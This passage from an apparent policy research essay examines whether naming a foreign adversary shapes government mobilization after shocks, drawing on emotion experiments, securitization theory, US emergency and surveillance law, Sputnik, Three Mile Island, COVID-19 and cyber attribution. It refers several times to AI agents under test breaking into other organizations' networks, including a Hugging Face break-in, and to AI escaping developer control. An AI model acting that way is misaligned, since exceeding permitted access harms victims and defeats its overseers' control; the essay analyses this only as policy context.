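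Fear may also matter more than Lambert's students suggested. *Terrified or Enraged?* (Wayne 2023) describes a much larger experiment with 5,499 American adults. Most read an invented news report of a terrorist attack that killed at least two people in the United States. The attackers were either jihadists or white nationalists, and the victims were either mall shoppers or troops at a base. Some participants then wrote about what made them angry about terrorism, and others about what frightened or reassured them. Both anger and fear raised support for retaliation, but only anger made people want it as a punishment. Anger was also the main reaction in social media posts after sixteen real attacks.

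According to Wayne, people feel angry when they judge an act to be both purposeful and unjust, whereas a sense of danger is enough to frighten them. In her experiment, arousing anger also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans over how to respond to the different attackers, which is one reason to doubt that polarization makes a common response impossible.

Other experiments suggest that a president can gain support even when people have no one to be angry at. Reminding people of their own mortality raised support for Bush during his first term. An epidemic or a dangerous machine could remind people of death just as well as an attack could.

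### An enemy is easier to face than chance

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in 1969 that people inflate the power of their enemies to avoid facing a world they can't control. *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) tested the idea in four studies. In the first, people who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after being reminded of hazards in the world around them. In the second, weakening people's sense of control over such hazards strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. In the third, people were especially likely to believe an enemy had influenced events when society looked disordered.

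An AI system that escapes its developer's control is an unusually pure case of what Becker had in mind. These results predict that some people will look for a person or a government behind such an event, and that more will do so if their own government seems to be struggling. They would be receptive to an official who offered them a culprit.

In the fourth study, however, people who felt a loss of control saw less risk around them and felt more in control after thinking about an enemy of uncertain power. People who feel safer have less reason to demand protection. Motro and Sullivan, in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, propose that anger at the enemy is part of how this effect works. If so, anger and the need for control may be largely one mechanism, which would also help explain why Lerner's angry participants saw less danger. If a government wants its citizens to accept years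 of expensive precautions, naming an enemy may make them more eager to punish someone and less interested in the precautions.

### What an outside enemy does to a group

These experiments deal with individuals, but a mobilization requires a country to act together. *Does America Need an Enemy?* (The National Interest, 2016) traces the idea that an enemy helps countries do this to the Roman historian Sallust, who blamed Rome's internal strife on the destruction of its great rival, Carthage. The article suggests that the lack of a foreign threat has also contributed to discord in the United States.

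The German sociologist Georg Simmel turned this into a general theory of groups in 1908. He argued that conflict with outsiders makes a group draw together and tolerate less dissent, and that some leaders find it wise to keep an enemy for that reason. He added that conflict can also split a group, because it forces members who had merely put up with each other to either cooperate or part ways.

Lewis Coser, in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), set out when an outside conflict unites a group and when it breaks the group up. For it to unite them, the members must already have some solidarity and think the group worth preserving, and they must see the threat as aimed at all of them. If they think it concerns only part of the group, or no longer care whether the group survives, the conflict is more likely to break the group up. Coser added that the threat need not be real as long as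 the members believe in it.

The AI espionage of 2025 and 2026 meets the second condition poorly, because a citizen who distrusts the FBI may not feel that a break-in there is an attack on him. The United States also meets the first condition less well than it once did, as Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply even about a war with Iran. A natural danger can meet both conditions, so a foreign hacking campaign against a divided country might unite people less than a flood that threatened all of a close-knit one.

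### A threat that nobody intends

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the best-known popular case that people need a villain in *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006). He argued that nobody worried about the coming destruction of the World Trade Center site because the cause would be melting ice rather than men with box cutters. He thought the site was more likely to flood in the next few decades than a terrorist was to explode a shoe bomb on an aircraft.

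Gilbert's explanation was that human brains are specialized for thinking about other people and what they are up to. The blogger Zuckerman summarized two of his examples. People worry more about anthrax, which kills almost no one, than about influenza, which kills a quarter to half a million people a year, because someone has to send anthrax. Gilbert also guessed that if lightning had struck a plane and the crash had destroyed the World Trade Center, nobody would remember the year.

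The guess about lightning is doubtful, because many people can date the sinking of the *Titanic* or the explosion at Chernobyl, which nobody intended. The comparison with climate change has a different weakness. Gilbert himself gave four reasons for public indifference to climate change: it has no villain, doesn't offend people's sense of decency, threatens the future more than the present, and happens too gradually to notice. Any of these might be enough to explain the indifference, so the comparison can't show how much the missing villain matters.

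Readers of the *Los Angeles Times*, which published the essay, raised other objections in *We are the villain* (2006). One pointed out that Europeans, who have the same brains, paid more than twice as much for petrol and drove less. Another thought people themselves were the villain.

Ozone loss is a better test, since it was also unintended and most of its harm lay in the future. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals responsible, which were used as refrigerants and in aerosol sprays. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. It helped that a small number of companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were within reach. The Protocol shows that governments can act on a threat without an enemy to blame, but it was regulation, so it doesn't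 show that they would mobilize their security services without one.

COVID-19 comes closer to showing that. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion, and that spring the US health and defence departments began Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme to develop and deliver vaccines. Most of the money went to households and businesses rather than security bodies, so the response as a whole was not a security mobilization. But the military took a large part in it, even though the danger was a virus. Influenza, Gilbert's own example, and COVID-19 are both natural accidents, so intent can't explain why governments tolerate influenza every winter but shut down their economies over COVID-19. The difference lay in how new the disease was, how fast it spread and how many people it might kill.

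An AI accident would resemble the pandemic more than climate change in how fast it unfolds. The break-in at Hugging Face took days, and a worse one could do its damage in an afternoon. By Gilbert's account, such an event would have every feature that alarms people except intention, and an AI agent pursuing a goal may look purposeful even when no person meant the harm.

### Anger at a company

Anger doesn't have to lead to war. Eadeh had some participants read about a child who died of cancer after his parents' insurer refused to pay for a more effective drug, and others read about terrorism. He found that emotion's effect on their attitudes depended on what had aroused it. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) reports that in Eadeh's earlier work, reminders of dangers in health care or the environment made people angry and moved their views on those issues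 to the left. In three newer experiments with over 2,000 participants, he and Lambert found that anger about terrorism made people more hawkish towards Islamists but didn't change their views of abortion or big business.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which anger about a private grievance made people view a hawk more favorably. To reconcile the two, Eadeh suggested that anger stays on its target when people are aware of its source and spreads to other matters when they are not. If he is right, the public will be angry at a negligent company if the government names it quickly. While the culprit is unknown, that anger is easier to direct elsewhere.

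A company that causes harm through carelessness doesn't escape blame either. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a research review, notes that people in many cultures blame intentional wrongs more than unintentional ones, but also blame someone for harm he should have foreseen. The British public took this view of the AI break-ins in 2026. When YouGov asked who bore most responsibility when AI systems under test got into other organizations' computers, 56% named the company that built and deployed the system and 8% named the government or regulators. When asked what should be done, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for the damage and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing.

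American opinion was similar even before the break-ins became public. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults would make companies disclose safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. In April, most voters surveyed for Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) preferred stricter rules even when the question mentioned a foreign rival.

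An incident may make people believe in the danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a messaging firm held in July and August. In the first round, the firm told participants that the heads of AI companies were warning of catastrophe, which did not persuade conservatives. In the second round, it told them about the Hugging Face break-in instead, and the risk suddenly seemed plausible to people who had dismissed it. Most had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified, even though it involved no foreign enemy. But the firm also changed other parts of its script between the rounds and didn't randomly assign people to them, so we can't attribute the whole change to the break-in. Participants in the first round had also supported the firm's proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

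Lambert doubted that a president could gain much from a disaster without an enemy. In 2010 he predicted that Barack Obama would get no lasting boost even if that year's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico ended quickly. He may well have been right about approval, but regulators don't need a popular president. People who are angry at an oil company or an AI company can want it punished without admiring the president.

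### From the laboratory to budgets and laws

Ames and Fiske suspect that their effect leads policymakers to spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism and too little on problems such as malnutrition, but they did not measure budgets. A government may also spend more on deliberate harm because it expects the attacker to strike again. Participants adding up the cost of a water shortage had no such reason to give a higher total, so the experiment isolates a bias that would be hard to find in a real budget.

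*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compares how judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of comparable harms on a nine-point scale. All three groups rated intentional harms as worse than accidental ones. The judges and attorneys rated intentional harms much as the others did but rated accidental harms as less severe, so the gap was wider among the professionals. Judges don't write budgets, and the law trains them to care about intent, but the study gives no support to the idea that experience removes the bias.

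These results are hard to apply to government funding because public anger may fade before a legislature approves or renews it. The experimenters measured opinions soon after showing people a film or a news report, but a legislature takes months to appropriate money and more months to renew it. The narrowness of the effect is a smaller problem, because officials who want money for a particular threat need support only on that threat.

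The most useful experiment on AI would describe the same incident to everyone and vary only whether it blamed China, an American company or the AI system itself. No known survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 does this, though a less visible one may exist. Such a study would need a fourth version, in which an American criminal carried out the attack. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a stronger reaction to China came from the intent or from the attacker being foreign. Wayne's design, which included both jihadists and white nationalists, could serve as a model.

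An experiment would do better to ask people how they would divide a fixed sum between the military, the cybersecurity agency, an AI regulator and unrelated needs such as hospitals than to ask about safety rules, which nearly nine in ten Americans already support, leaving little room to detect a difference. If people divided the money the same way whether the version they read had a Chinese or an American attacker, the attacker's intent would matter rather than nationality. If only the Chinese version moved money to the military, that would be the first direct evidence that a foreign adversary changes what the public wants done about an AI incident.

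## What an adversary gives to laws, budgets and agencies

Officials can mobilize while the public stays calm. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) reports that the social psychologist Donald Michael argued in October 1958 that this had happened after Sputnik. In one poll, 13% of Americans thought their country had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. Michael concluded that most of the alarm was in Washington, where policymakers had mistaken the newspapers' excitement for the public's mood. The opinion analyst Samuel Lubell partly disagreed, because he felt that people in New Jersey had misgivings even though they acted unconcerned.

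Within a year of the Sputnik launch, the United States had a presidential science adviser, a military research agency, a civilian space agency and a federal programme for science education. A hostile state can evidently lead a government to create agencies and pass laws, whatever the public feels.

### Missions and rivals

When a hostile state causes a shock, defence departments and intelligence services already have people who study that state and projects that need money. *Eisenhower for Our Time* recounts that on the day Sputnik was launched, Wernher von Braun, who directed the US Army's missile agency, told the incoming defense secretary that he could put up a satellite in sixty days. One of his rockets had climbed high enough to do it in September 1956, but he was under orders not to put a satellite in its nose cone. The Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957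 to review a $40 billion plan for bomb shelters, went beyond its task and recommended other defence measures costing an extra $3–5 billion a year. Its report reached the National Security Council a month after Sputnik, which had won a hearing for both the existing rocket and the committee. After a shock with no hostile state behind it, security agencies would have fewer such proposals ready.

Some of those who pressed for action had their own motives. The book summarizes the argument of the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who blames the crisis on politicians and journalists and adds that defence contractors and scientists saw a chance of more research money. Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the Senate, began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch. According to NASA's history of the period, he saw an issue that mattered to the nation and could also advance his career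 and his party.

A hostile state also gives officials something to measure themselves against. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and the second Soviet satellite 1,121, while the first American Vanguard satellite to reach orbit weighed three and a half pounds. Members of Congress could ask when the country would catch up without understanding rocketry. Raymond Bauer, another psychologist at the 1958 seminar, said that even people building space vehicles often had to justify their work as a way of keeping ahead of the Russians.

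The comparison was misleading. Soviet satellites were heavy partly because Soviet engineers couldn't yet make light instruments. Eisenhower knew from U-2 spy plane photographs that the Soviet Union had made no preparations to deploy long-range missiles and was at most a few months ahead in developing them. But he kept the flights secret, so he couldn't use the photographs to answer his critics, and he accepted about $2 billion of extra defence spending that he thought unnecessary. Other governments may face the same difficulty, since officials who know a rival is weak often can't publish the proof.

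A country can also mobilize to meet a target. In May 2020 the US government set out to have 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. It missed that number, but regulators authorized two vaccines before Christmas. Doses were easy to understand and count. Officials would struggle to find an equally clear target for keeping AI systems under control, so a rival might be more useful in AI policy than it was in the pandemic.

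### Powers that need a foreign source

A foreign culprit also gives officials legal powers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency can freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* requires the threat to be "unusual and extraordinary" and to have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A president can use the powers only to deal with that threat, and each new threat requires a new declaration.

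The condition concerns where a threat comes from, so it doesn't strictly require an enemy. Suppose a flaw in a Chinese company's open-weight model damaged American networks, though nobody in China intended it. A president could plausibly use the Act against the company. If an American company had published the same model, the president would have to argue that a substantial part of the threat came from abroad, and the Act would still give him little power over the company's own property.

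Congress attached a similar condition to a 2024 law on cyberattacks in the same title, *War and National Defense*. The law lets the president impose sanctions on a "foreign person" responsible for serious attacks launched or directed from abroad. A ransomware gang in another country would qualify, whether or not it worked for a government.

Surveillance law depends more on a target's allegiance than on its location. The U.S. Congress' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978) requires investigators to target a "foreign power" or an "agent of a foreign power". Foreign powers include foreign governments, terrorist groups and foreign political organizations. The Act classes a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person", so investigators could not normally use it against one unless the company was working for a foreign power. An AI system could not be an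 agent of a foreign power by itself, because the Act's definition of a person covers only individuals, groups, companies and the like. The broadest surveillance powers apply to foreign governments. The attorney general can authorize up to a year of surveillance without a court order on channels that only such governments use, if it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

This condition has obstructed investigators. In August 2001 FBI agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who had aroused suspicion at a flight school, and wanted to search his laptop. FBI headquarters doubted that they could link him to a foreign power, and nobody searched the laptop until after the September 11 attacks. Congress loosened the rule in 2004. Under its "lone wolf" amendment, a foreigner who engages in international terrorism counts as an agent of a foreign power even if nobody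 can tie him to one (Bazan and Yeh 2006, *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*). Congress thus kept the foreign-agent requirement but widened the definition, and only for foreigners. The amendment lapsed in March 2020, except for investigations already under way.

The US rules on the technology supply chain depend on a list of foreign adversaries. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over technology from companies "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of foreign adversaries" (quoted in Federal Register 2024). In August 2026 the eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The commerce secretary can add to the list immediately, without notice or public comment, if he finds "a long-term pattern or serious instances" of conduct that harms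 American security. The department can then block a deal it judges too risky with a supplier under a listed government's control, even if the supplier has never harmed anyone. Officials can therefore use these rules without waiting for a shock or attributing one to anyone.

The wording is loosest in the defense supply-chain statute, in the *Armed Forces* title of the U.S. Code. It lets the defense secretary or the head of a military service exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to reduce "the risk that an adversary may sabotage" them. The official must first find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The statute doesn't define "adversary" or add the word "foreign". A reader could take the word to mean a foreign state, as the military normally does, but the gap leaves room for other uses, and the Defense Department has applied the label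 to Anthropic, an American company.

Conditions like these encourage officials to describe a problem as foreign. In May 2020 Trump used the economic powers act to protect the electricity grid. His order, which appears in the notes to *War and National Defense*, begins with a finding that "foreign adversaries are increasingly creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in the grid. The finding may well have been correct, but Trump could not have used the act to protect the grid from storms, which cause most large power cuts in the United States.

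The next table applies the conditions to three kinds of AI event. It shows what the wording allows, but a court might read some of that wording more narrowly.

| Power | A listed state's intelligence service breaks in | A gang abroad breaks in | An American company's AI agents break in during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | Available | Available | Only if a substantial part of the threat lies abroad |
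| Cyber sanctions | Available | Available | Not against an American company |
| Foreign-intelligence surveillance | Available | Only if the gang works for a foreign power or counts as a terrorist group | Not normally available |
| Technology supply-chain rules | Available against suppliers under that state's control | Available only if a listed adversary controls the supplier | Not normally available |
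| Defence supply-chain statute | Available | Unclear | Unclear |
| National emergency declaration | Available | Available | Available |
| Defense Production Act | Available | Available | Available |

### Powers that need no enemy

The last two rows come from laws with no foreign condition. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency without saying who or what caused it. The declaration gives him little by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains that he must name the statutes he intends to use. Each of those statutes can carry its own condition, as the economic powers act does.

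Under the 1976 act, a president can call up reservists for a disease as well as for an attack. Three days after September 11, Bush declared an emergency over the attacks and the threat of more, and named a set of military statutes, including one for calling up reservists. On 13 March 2020, Trump declared an emergency over the coronavirus outbreak, which gave his health secretary the power to waive rules on public health insurance and medical privacy. Two weeks later, Trump used the same statute as Bush to call up reservists for the pandemic. The law would have let him use the military from the start, but his first declaration reflected what he wanted to do that day.

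The emergencies also differed in length. Presidents renewed Bush's declaration every year, and President Biden did so in September 2023 because the terrorist threat continued. Congress ended the pandemic emergency in April 2023, after three years. An adversary who might strike again gives officials a reason to keep their powers, whereas doctors can eventually treat a virus as an ordinary disease. An emergency declared after an AI accident could be short or long, since nobody can be sure that a flaw in widely used systems has gone.

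A president can also move military money without a foreign adversary. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency over migration at the southern border and took money for his wall from the military construction budget and other sources. Biden ended the emergency in 2021 and called it unwarranted. This shows that the condition for declaring an emergency is easy to meet, but a successor may cancel a programme that depends on one.

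The Defense Production Act is more useful for building things. It lets the government pay for new production and make companies put its orders first. Congress passed it in 1950 because of the Korean War but has gradually expanded what counts as national defence, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). The definition in govinfo's copy of the US Code now covers "homeland security, stockpiling, space" and preparation for natural disasters, and doesn't mention an enemy.

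In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make American companies that train very powerful AI models report on their safety tests. In the same order he used the emergency economic powers to make cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who trained such models on their machines. The two parts of the order follow the statutes' division between domestic and foreign. The domestic part produced only reports, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the order never tested how far a government could use the act against AI companies at home.

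American law therefore gives some support to the idea that a foreign adversary changes the kind of response, but not to the stronger claim that nothing happens without one. Officials can quickly use sanctions, secret surveillance and import bans against foreigners. Against a domestic company, they mostly have subpoenas, lawsuits and production orders, and anything stronger may require a new law.

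### Threats without enemies

Securitization theory also doesn't require an enemy. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which treats security as something people do with words. A speaker, usually a political leader or an official, claims that something valuable, such as a state, a nation's culture, a currency or a species, faces a threat to its existence. The speaker asks an audience to accept measures that would normally be out of bounds, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights. Unless the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue.

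Buzan and his colleagues apply this sequence to the environment and the economy as well as to armies. They say some conditions make success more likely, including the speaker's authority and a kind of threat people already fear, such as tanks on a border or polluted water. On this account, a hostile state helps a speaker because people already fear hostile states. A speaker who wanted to securitize an AI accident would have to explain the threat first.

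Buzan and his colleagues count an issue as securitized once the audience would accept emergency measures, even if the government never adopts any, so securitization can happen without mobilization. A president might persuade the country that runaway AI threatens its survival and still fail to get a budget through Congress. A full account of mobilization therefore also has to explain which agency takes up the threat and what it can do about it. An adversary could matter there even if it didn't matter to the audience.

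Guo and Zhang (2026) make a similar criticism in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, arguing that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but explains little of what governments do next. They analysed which words occur together in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in European Union texts, "robustness" in American texts and "stability" in Chinese texts. They conclude that each government fits AI into the institutions it already has, which are mainly product certification in the EU, sector-by-sector risk management in the US and information control in China.

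If that is right, existing institutions would shape the response to an AI shock at least as much as whoever is to blame for it. None of the leading terms Guo and Zhang list for any of the three refers to a foreign rival. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because they studied laws and policy frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, and a rival would be more prominent in defence budgets and intelligence assessments.

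Naming a rival doesn't guarantee that an audience will see it as a threat. In *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), the independent researcher Antonio Max gives the example of Europe's use of Chinese AI hardware, which American officials have presented as a security threat. Many European companies have commercial reasons to resist that idea, and Max considers the outcome uncertain.

### Whether security bodies suit such threats

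The political scientist Daniel Deudney thought that people should not treat problems that have no enemy as matters of national security. In 1990, with the Cold War ending, several writers had proposed doing so with environmental damage, and Deudney replied in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security*. His main argument was that environmental damage has little in common with organized violence. Violence is intentional, while environmental damage is mostly a side effect of what people do for other reasons. Violence usually sets one nation against another, whereas pollution crosses borders and comes from the victims' own country as often as from abroad.

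Deudney also thought that military threats and environmental damage called for different organizations. Armies are secretive and centralized and rely on expensive specialized equipment, and citizens can leave the work of defence to them. Protecting the environment requires millions of people to change how they farm, travel and heat their homes, which soldiers can't do for them. Deudney understood the appeal of the urgency and willingness to sacrifice that war brings out, but he doubted that anyone could safely use them for other causes. Nationalism tends to divide the world into us and them, which would make cooperation between countries harder. He also warned that if every great evil counts as a security threat, the term no longer distinguishes anything.

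One reply is that an unintended harm can be as bad as an attack. Marc Levy accepted in *Is the Environment a National Security Issue?* (1995) that ozone loss and climate change could hurt Americans badly enough to count as security risks, although he was sceptical of many other claims about the environment and security. Thomas Homer-Dixon in effect replied to Deudney's separate judgment that environmental damage would seldom cause wars. Homer-Dixon's case studies of the early 1990s linked shortages of land, water and forests to violence, mostly within poor countries. If he was right, the military has an ordinary professional interest in such shortages, but only because they lead to fighting.

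A more practical reply is that security agencies have resources other people need. In the early 1990s, the CIA gave a group of civilian scientists access to secret satellite images so that they could study the environment. The agency could help without running environmental policy. Wæver shared much of Deudney's worry. He thought that calling something a security issue tends to hand it to the state and its security professionals, and that it is usually better to return issues to ordinary politics.

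Deudney's arguments apply unevenly to AI. An army is poorly suited to dealing with a company that skips safety tests, because the remedy is for its engineers to work differently, and inspectors can enforce that. An AI agent loose in other people's networks is closer to what security services handle. It acts quickly and against resistance, and the people best able to trace and stop it may be those who already trace foreign hackers. The break-in at Hugging Face was both kinds of problem. Under Deudney's test of whether an organization's skills fit the harm, security bodies would step in for a few days or weeks and then hand such a case back to regulators, whether or not there was an enemy.

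### Sputnik, Three Mile Island and the pandemic

Three American shocks provide a rough check of these ideas. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. Part of the core melted, but no one died.

| Shock | Cause | Culprit | Time to act | Who ran the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
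| Sputnik, October 1957 | A Soviet satellite launch | The Soviet Union | Science adviser in five weeks; military research agency (ARPA) in about four months; NASA and the education act in ten to eleven months | The Defense Department for ARPA; civilian bodies for space and education |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | A stuck valve and operators' mistakes | The company running the plant, its supplier and the regulator | Presidential commission in two weeks; the industry's inspection body in nine months; reorganized regulator in 1980 | The civilian regulator and the power companies |
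| COVID-19, early 2020 | A new virus | None established | National emergency in March; Operation Warp Speed in May; first vaccine in December | The health and defence departments jointly, with a general in charge of operations |

The Sputnik case best fits the claim that an adversary makes a mobilization larger. It can't show that an adversary is necessary, because there was one. The United States was already mobilized against the Soviet Union, and its spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. After Sputnik, it added $2 billion for defence and created ARPA, which took charge of military space projects so that the armed services would stop competing over them. Eisenhower still resisted much of what his critics wanted and conceded less than the Gaither Committee had proposed, which is evidence against the claim that naming a hostile state is enough.

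The response to Sputnik also suggests that a foreign adversary can justify new spending without determining whether the military or civilians carry out the work. Eisenhower first wanted to leave space to the Pentagon and saw little point in exploring it. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he told Republican leaders in February 1958. His science adviser, James Killian, persuaded him that a civilian agency should run non-military projects, and he signed the law creating NASA on 29 July. The National Defense Education Act, which he signed on 2 September, was also civilian. His officials had begun planning to improve mathematics and science teaching before the launch, when a fight over desegregation had blocked federal money for classrooms. Eisenhower told Congress that the new programme would bear directly on national security, and it passed fairly easily.

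The response to Three Mile Island is the clearest support for the idea that regulators lead when there is no foreign state to blame. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, which criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as severely as it did the company that ran the plant. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power in 1980, and the regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency plans. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors grade each plant against the best in the industry, which gave the companies a standard to meet without a foreign rival. The companies had good reason to cooperate, since another accident at any one plant could have turned the country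 against all of them.

Carter gave the job of planning for emergencies outside the plants to the new Federal Emergency Management Agency, which also handled civil defence. This fits less well, because it was a small transfer toward a security body even though nobody had accused a foreign state of anything.

Three Mile Island also did far less harm than the pandemic, and that alone might explain the modest response. After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, another reactor accident with no enemy behind it, the Soviet government sent large numbers of soldiers and reservists to clean up. It was not a pure security mobilization, since a civilian-led commission directed the work and the Soviet state used soldiers for many civilian jobs. But it suggests that a government will bring in its army after a bad enough accident.

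Operation Warp Speed is stronger evidence against the literal version of the claim. It began after COVID-19 had killed more than 80,000 Americans. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug-company executive, was its chief scientific adviser, and General Gustave Perna ran its operations. About 60 of its roughly 90 leaders were military officials, according to an organization chart published by the news site STAT in September 2020. Army contracting officers handled many of the purchases, and the government used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers' orders priority. By the end of the year the programme had cost about $18 billion. That is about as much, in 2020 prices, as the $2 billion in extra defence spending that Eisenhower conceded after Sputnik, so a programme with no enemy could draw as much money. However, the two sums measure different things, and neither covers the whole response to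 its shock.

A defender of the claim can answer that the health department provided most of the money for the pandemic programme, private companies did the science, and the military contributed its skill in moving supplies. That is a fair description, and it makes the programme a borderline case of a mobilization run mainly by security bodies. But the same standard has to apply to the Sputnik response, in which civilians ran NASA and the education programme. That leaves ARPA and the missile budget as the parts that count. The pandemic produced nothing quite like them, though it also gave the armed forces no one to fight.

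## Naming a foreign state: evidence, decision and two AI cases

Before officials can use a hostile state to justify money or powers, someone has to identify the state and say publicly that it was responsible. Governments often identify the state without publicly accusing it. In 2025 and 2026 investigators linked two sets of AI-assisted break-ins to China, but by early December 2026 the US government had not formally accused China of either.

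### Machine, operator and sponsor

Attributing an attack can mean finding the machine it came from, the person who launched it or the party ultimately responsible. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* shows how much these can differ with an invented attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the computer of Karen, an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken control of it from Greece. The head of the group is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer mentioned that the San Francisco site was giving him trouble, but they didn't talk about hacking.

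An investigator who traced the machines would reach Arkansas and, with luck, Greece. One who identified the person at the keyboard would find a Chinese citizen. The responsible party might be George, the crime group or the Russian state, and log files cannot settle which. That depends partly on whether a complaint over dinner counts as a request. Lin says attribution at this level involves law, policy and politics as well as facts.

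In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe how uncertainty grows as analysts investigate an intrusion. Analysts can often work out how an intruder got in from the traces left behind. To explain why, they need hypotheses about motive that they can test only indirectly, and by the time they advise a minister they are relying on a good deal of judgement. Rid and Buchanan also think that governments put more effort into finding a culprit when the damage is greater. A quiet theft of data may therefore go without a named culprit because nobody paid for a long investigation.

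Attribution in the usual sense starts once investigators have decided that somebody meant harm. Lin excludes computers that misbehave because of a fault or a user's mistake. An AI agent complicates this sequence because it can break into a network in a way that looks deliberate even though no person ordered it. During the five days in July 2026 when nobody outside OpenAI could say who had broken into Hugging Face, a foreign state was a reasonable suspect.

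### Models and tools that anyone can use

When a hacker rents an AI model from an American company, the victim may find signs of the model's work, but those don't show who typed the instructions. The company can see more, including the hours the hacker works. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours are easy to fake, although investigators rely on them widely. They also describe how the security firm Kaspersky connected one espionage program to Spanish speakers through slang in its code. That kind of clue may become rarer if a model writes the code. The careless mistakes through which investigators have caught many hackers may also become rarer, since an operator has fewer chances to make them when an AI agent does most of the work.

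A freely published tool that thousands of people have copied is poor evidence about who used it, whatever its author's nationality. In an invented example, an investigator starts out thinking a state and a gang are equally likely to be behind a break-in. If 80% of the state's break-ins and 60% of the gang's involve a popular tool, finding that tool raises the probability that the state was responsible only from 50% to 57%. Finding a private tool that appears in 30% of the state's break-ins and 1% of the gang's would raise it to 97%.

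### The decision to announce

Once a government is fairly sure of the culprit, it can tell the public, tell the culprit privately or keep the knowledge to itself and perhaps a few partners. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, say the choice should take into account the quality of the intelligence, the severity of the incident, relations with the country concerned and what the government is ready to do afterwards. They argue that more public accusations are not always better.

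What an accusation can achieve depends on the government's aim, which might be to establish what counts as acceptable behaviour, deter the attacker, make the attacker waste time rebuilding tools, or get network owners to protect themselves. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that exposure interrupted the groups' work but did not deter them. Rid and Buchanan report that after the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the unit's hacking stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level for nearly 160 days.

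Governments can also vary how explicitly they accuse a state. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, described an attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. Newspapers took this as an accusation, though he had not made one. In May 2014 the Justice Department went much further and indicted five officers of the Chinese unit that Mandiant had already exposed. Rid and Buchanan note that the indictment contained less technical evidence than Mandiant's report. Governments hold back evidence to protect their sources, as Eisenhower did with the U-2 photographs, while security companies compete to publish theirs. A company may therefore name a state months before any government does, or when no government will.

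### When silence pays

In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) use game theory to work out when the victim of a cyberattack is better off keeping quiet. In their two-player "blame game", the attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly.

Edwards and colleagues call an attacker "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it. A state might not be vulnerable because nobody can prove what it did, or because the victim has no suitable way to hit back. A "knowledgeable" victim can tell whether its attacker is vulnerable, while any other victim has only an estimate, *v*, of the probability that it is. The attacker doesn't know whether the victim is knowledgeable and has only an estimate, *k*, of the probability that it is.

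The payoffs for the victim are these:

- It gains *g* by blaming a vulnerable attacker.
- It loses *C* by blaming one that is not vulnerable, because it looks weak or invites retaliation. A knowledgeable victim loses a smaller amount, *c*.
- It loses *n* by staying silent. A knowledgeable victim loses a larger amount, *N*, since people are angrier at a government that knows the culprit and does nothing.

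A victim that isn't knowledgeable can expect a payoff of *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* from blaming and −*n* from silence, so blaming is better when *v* is greater than (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*).

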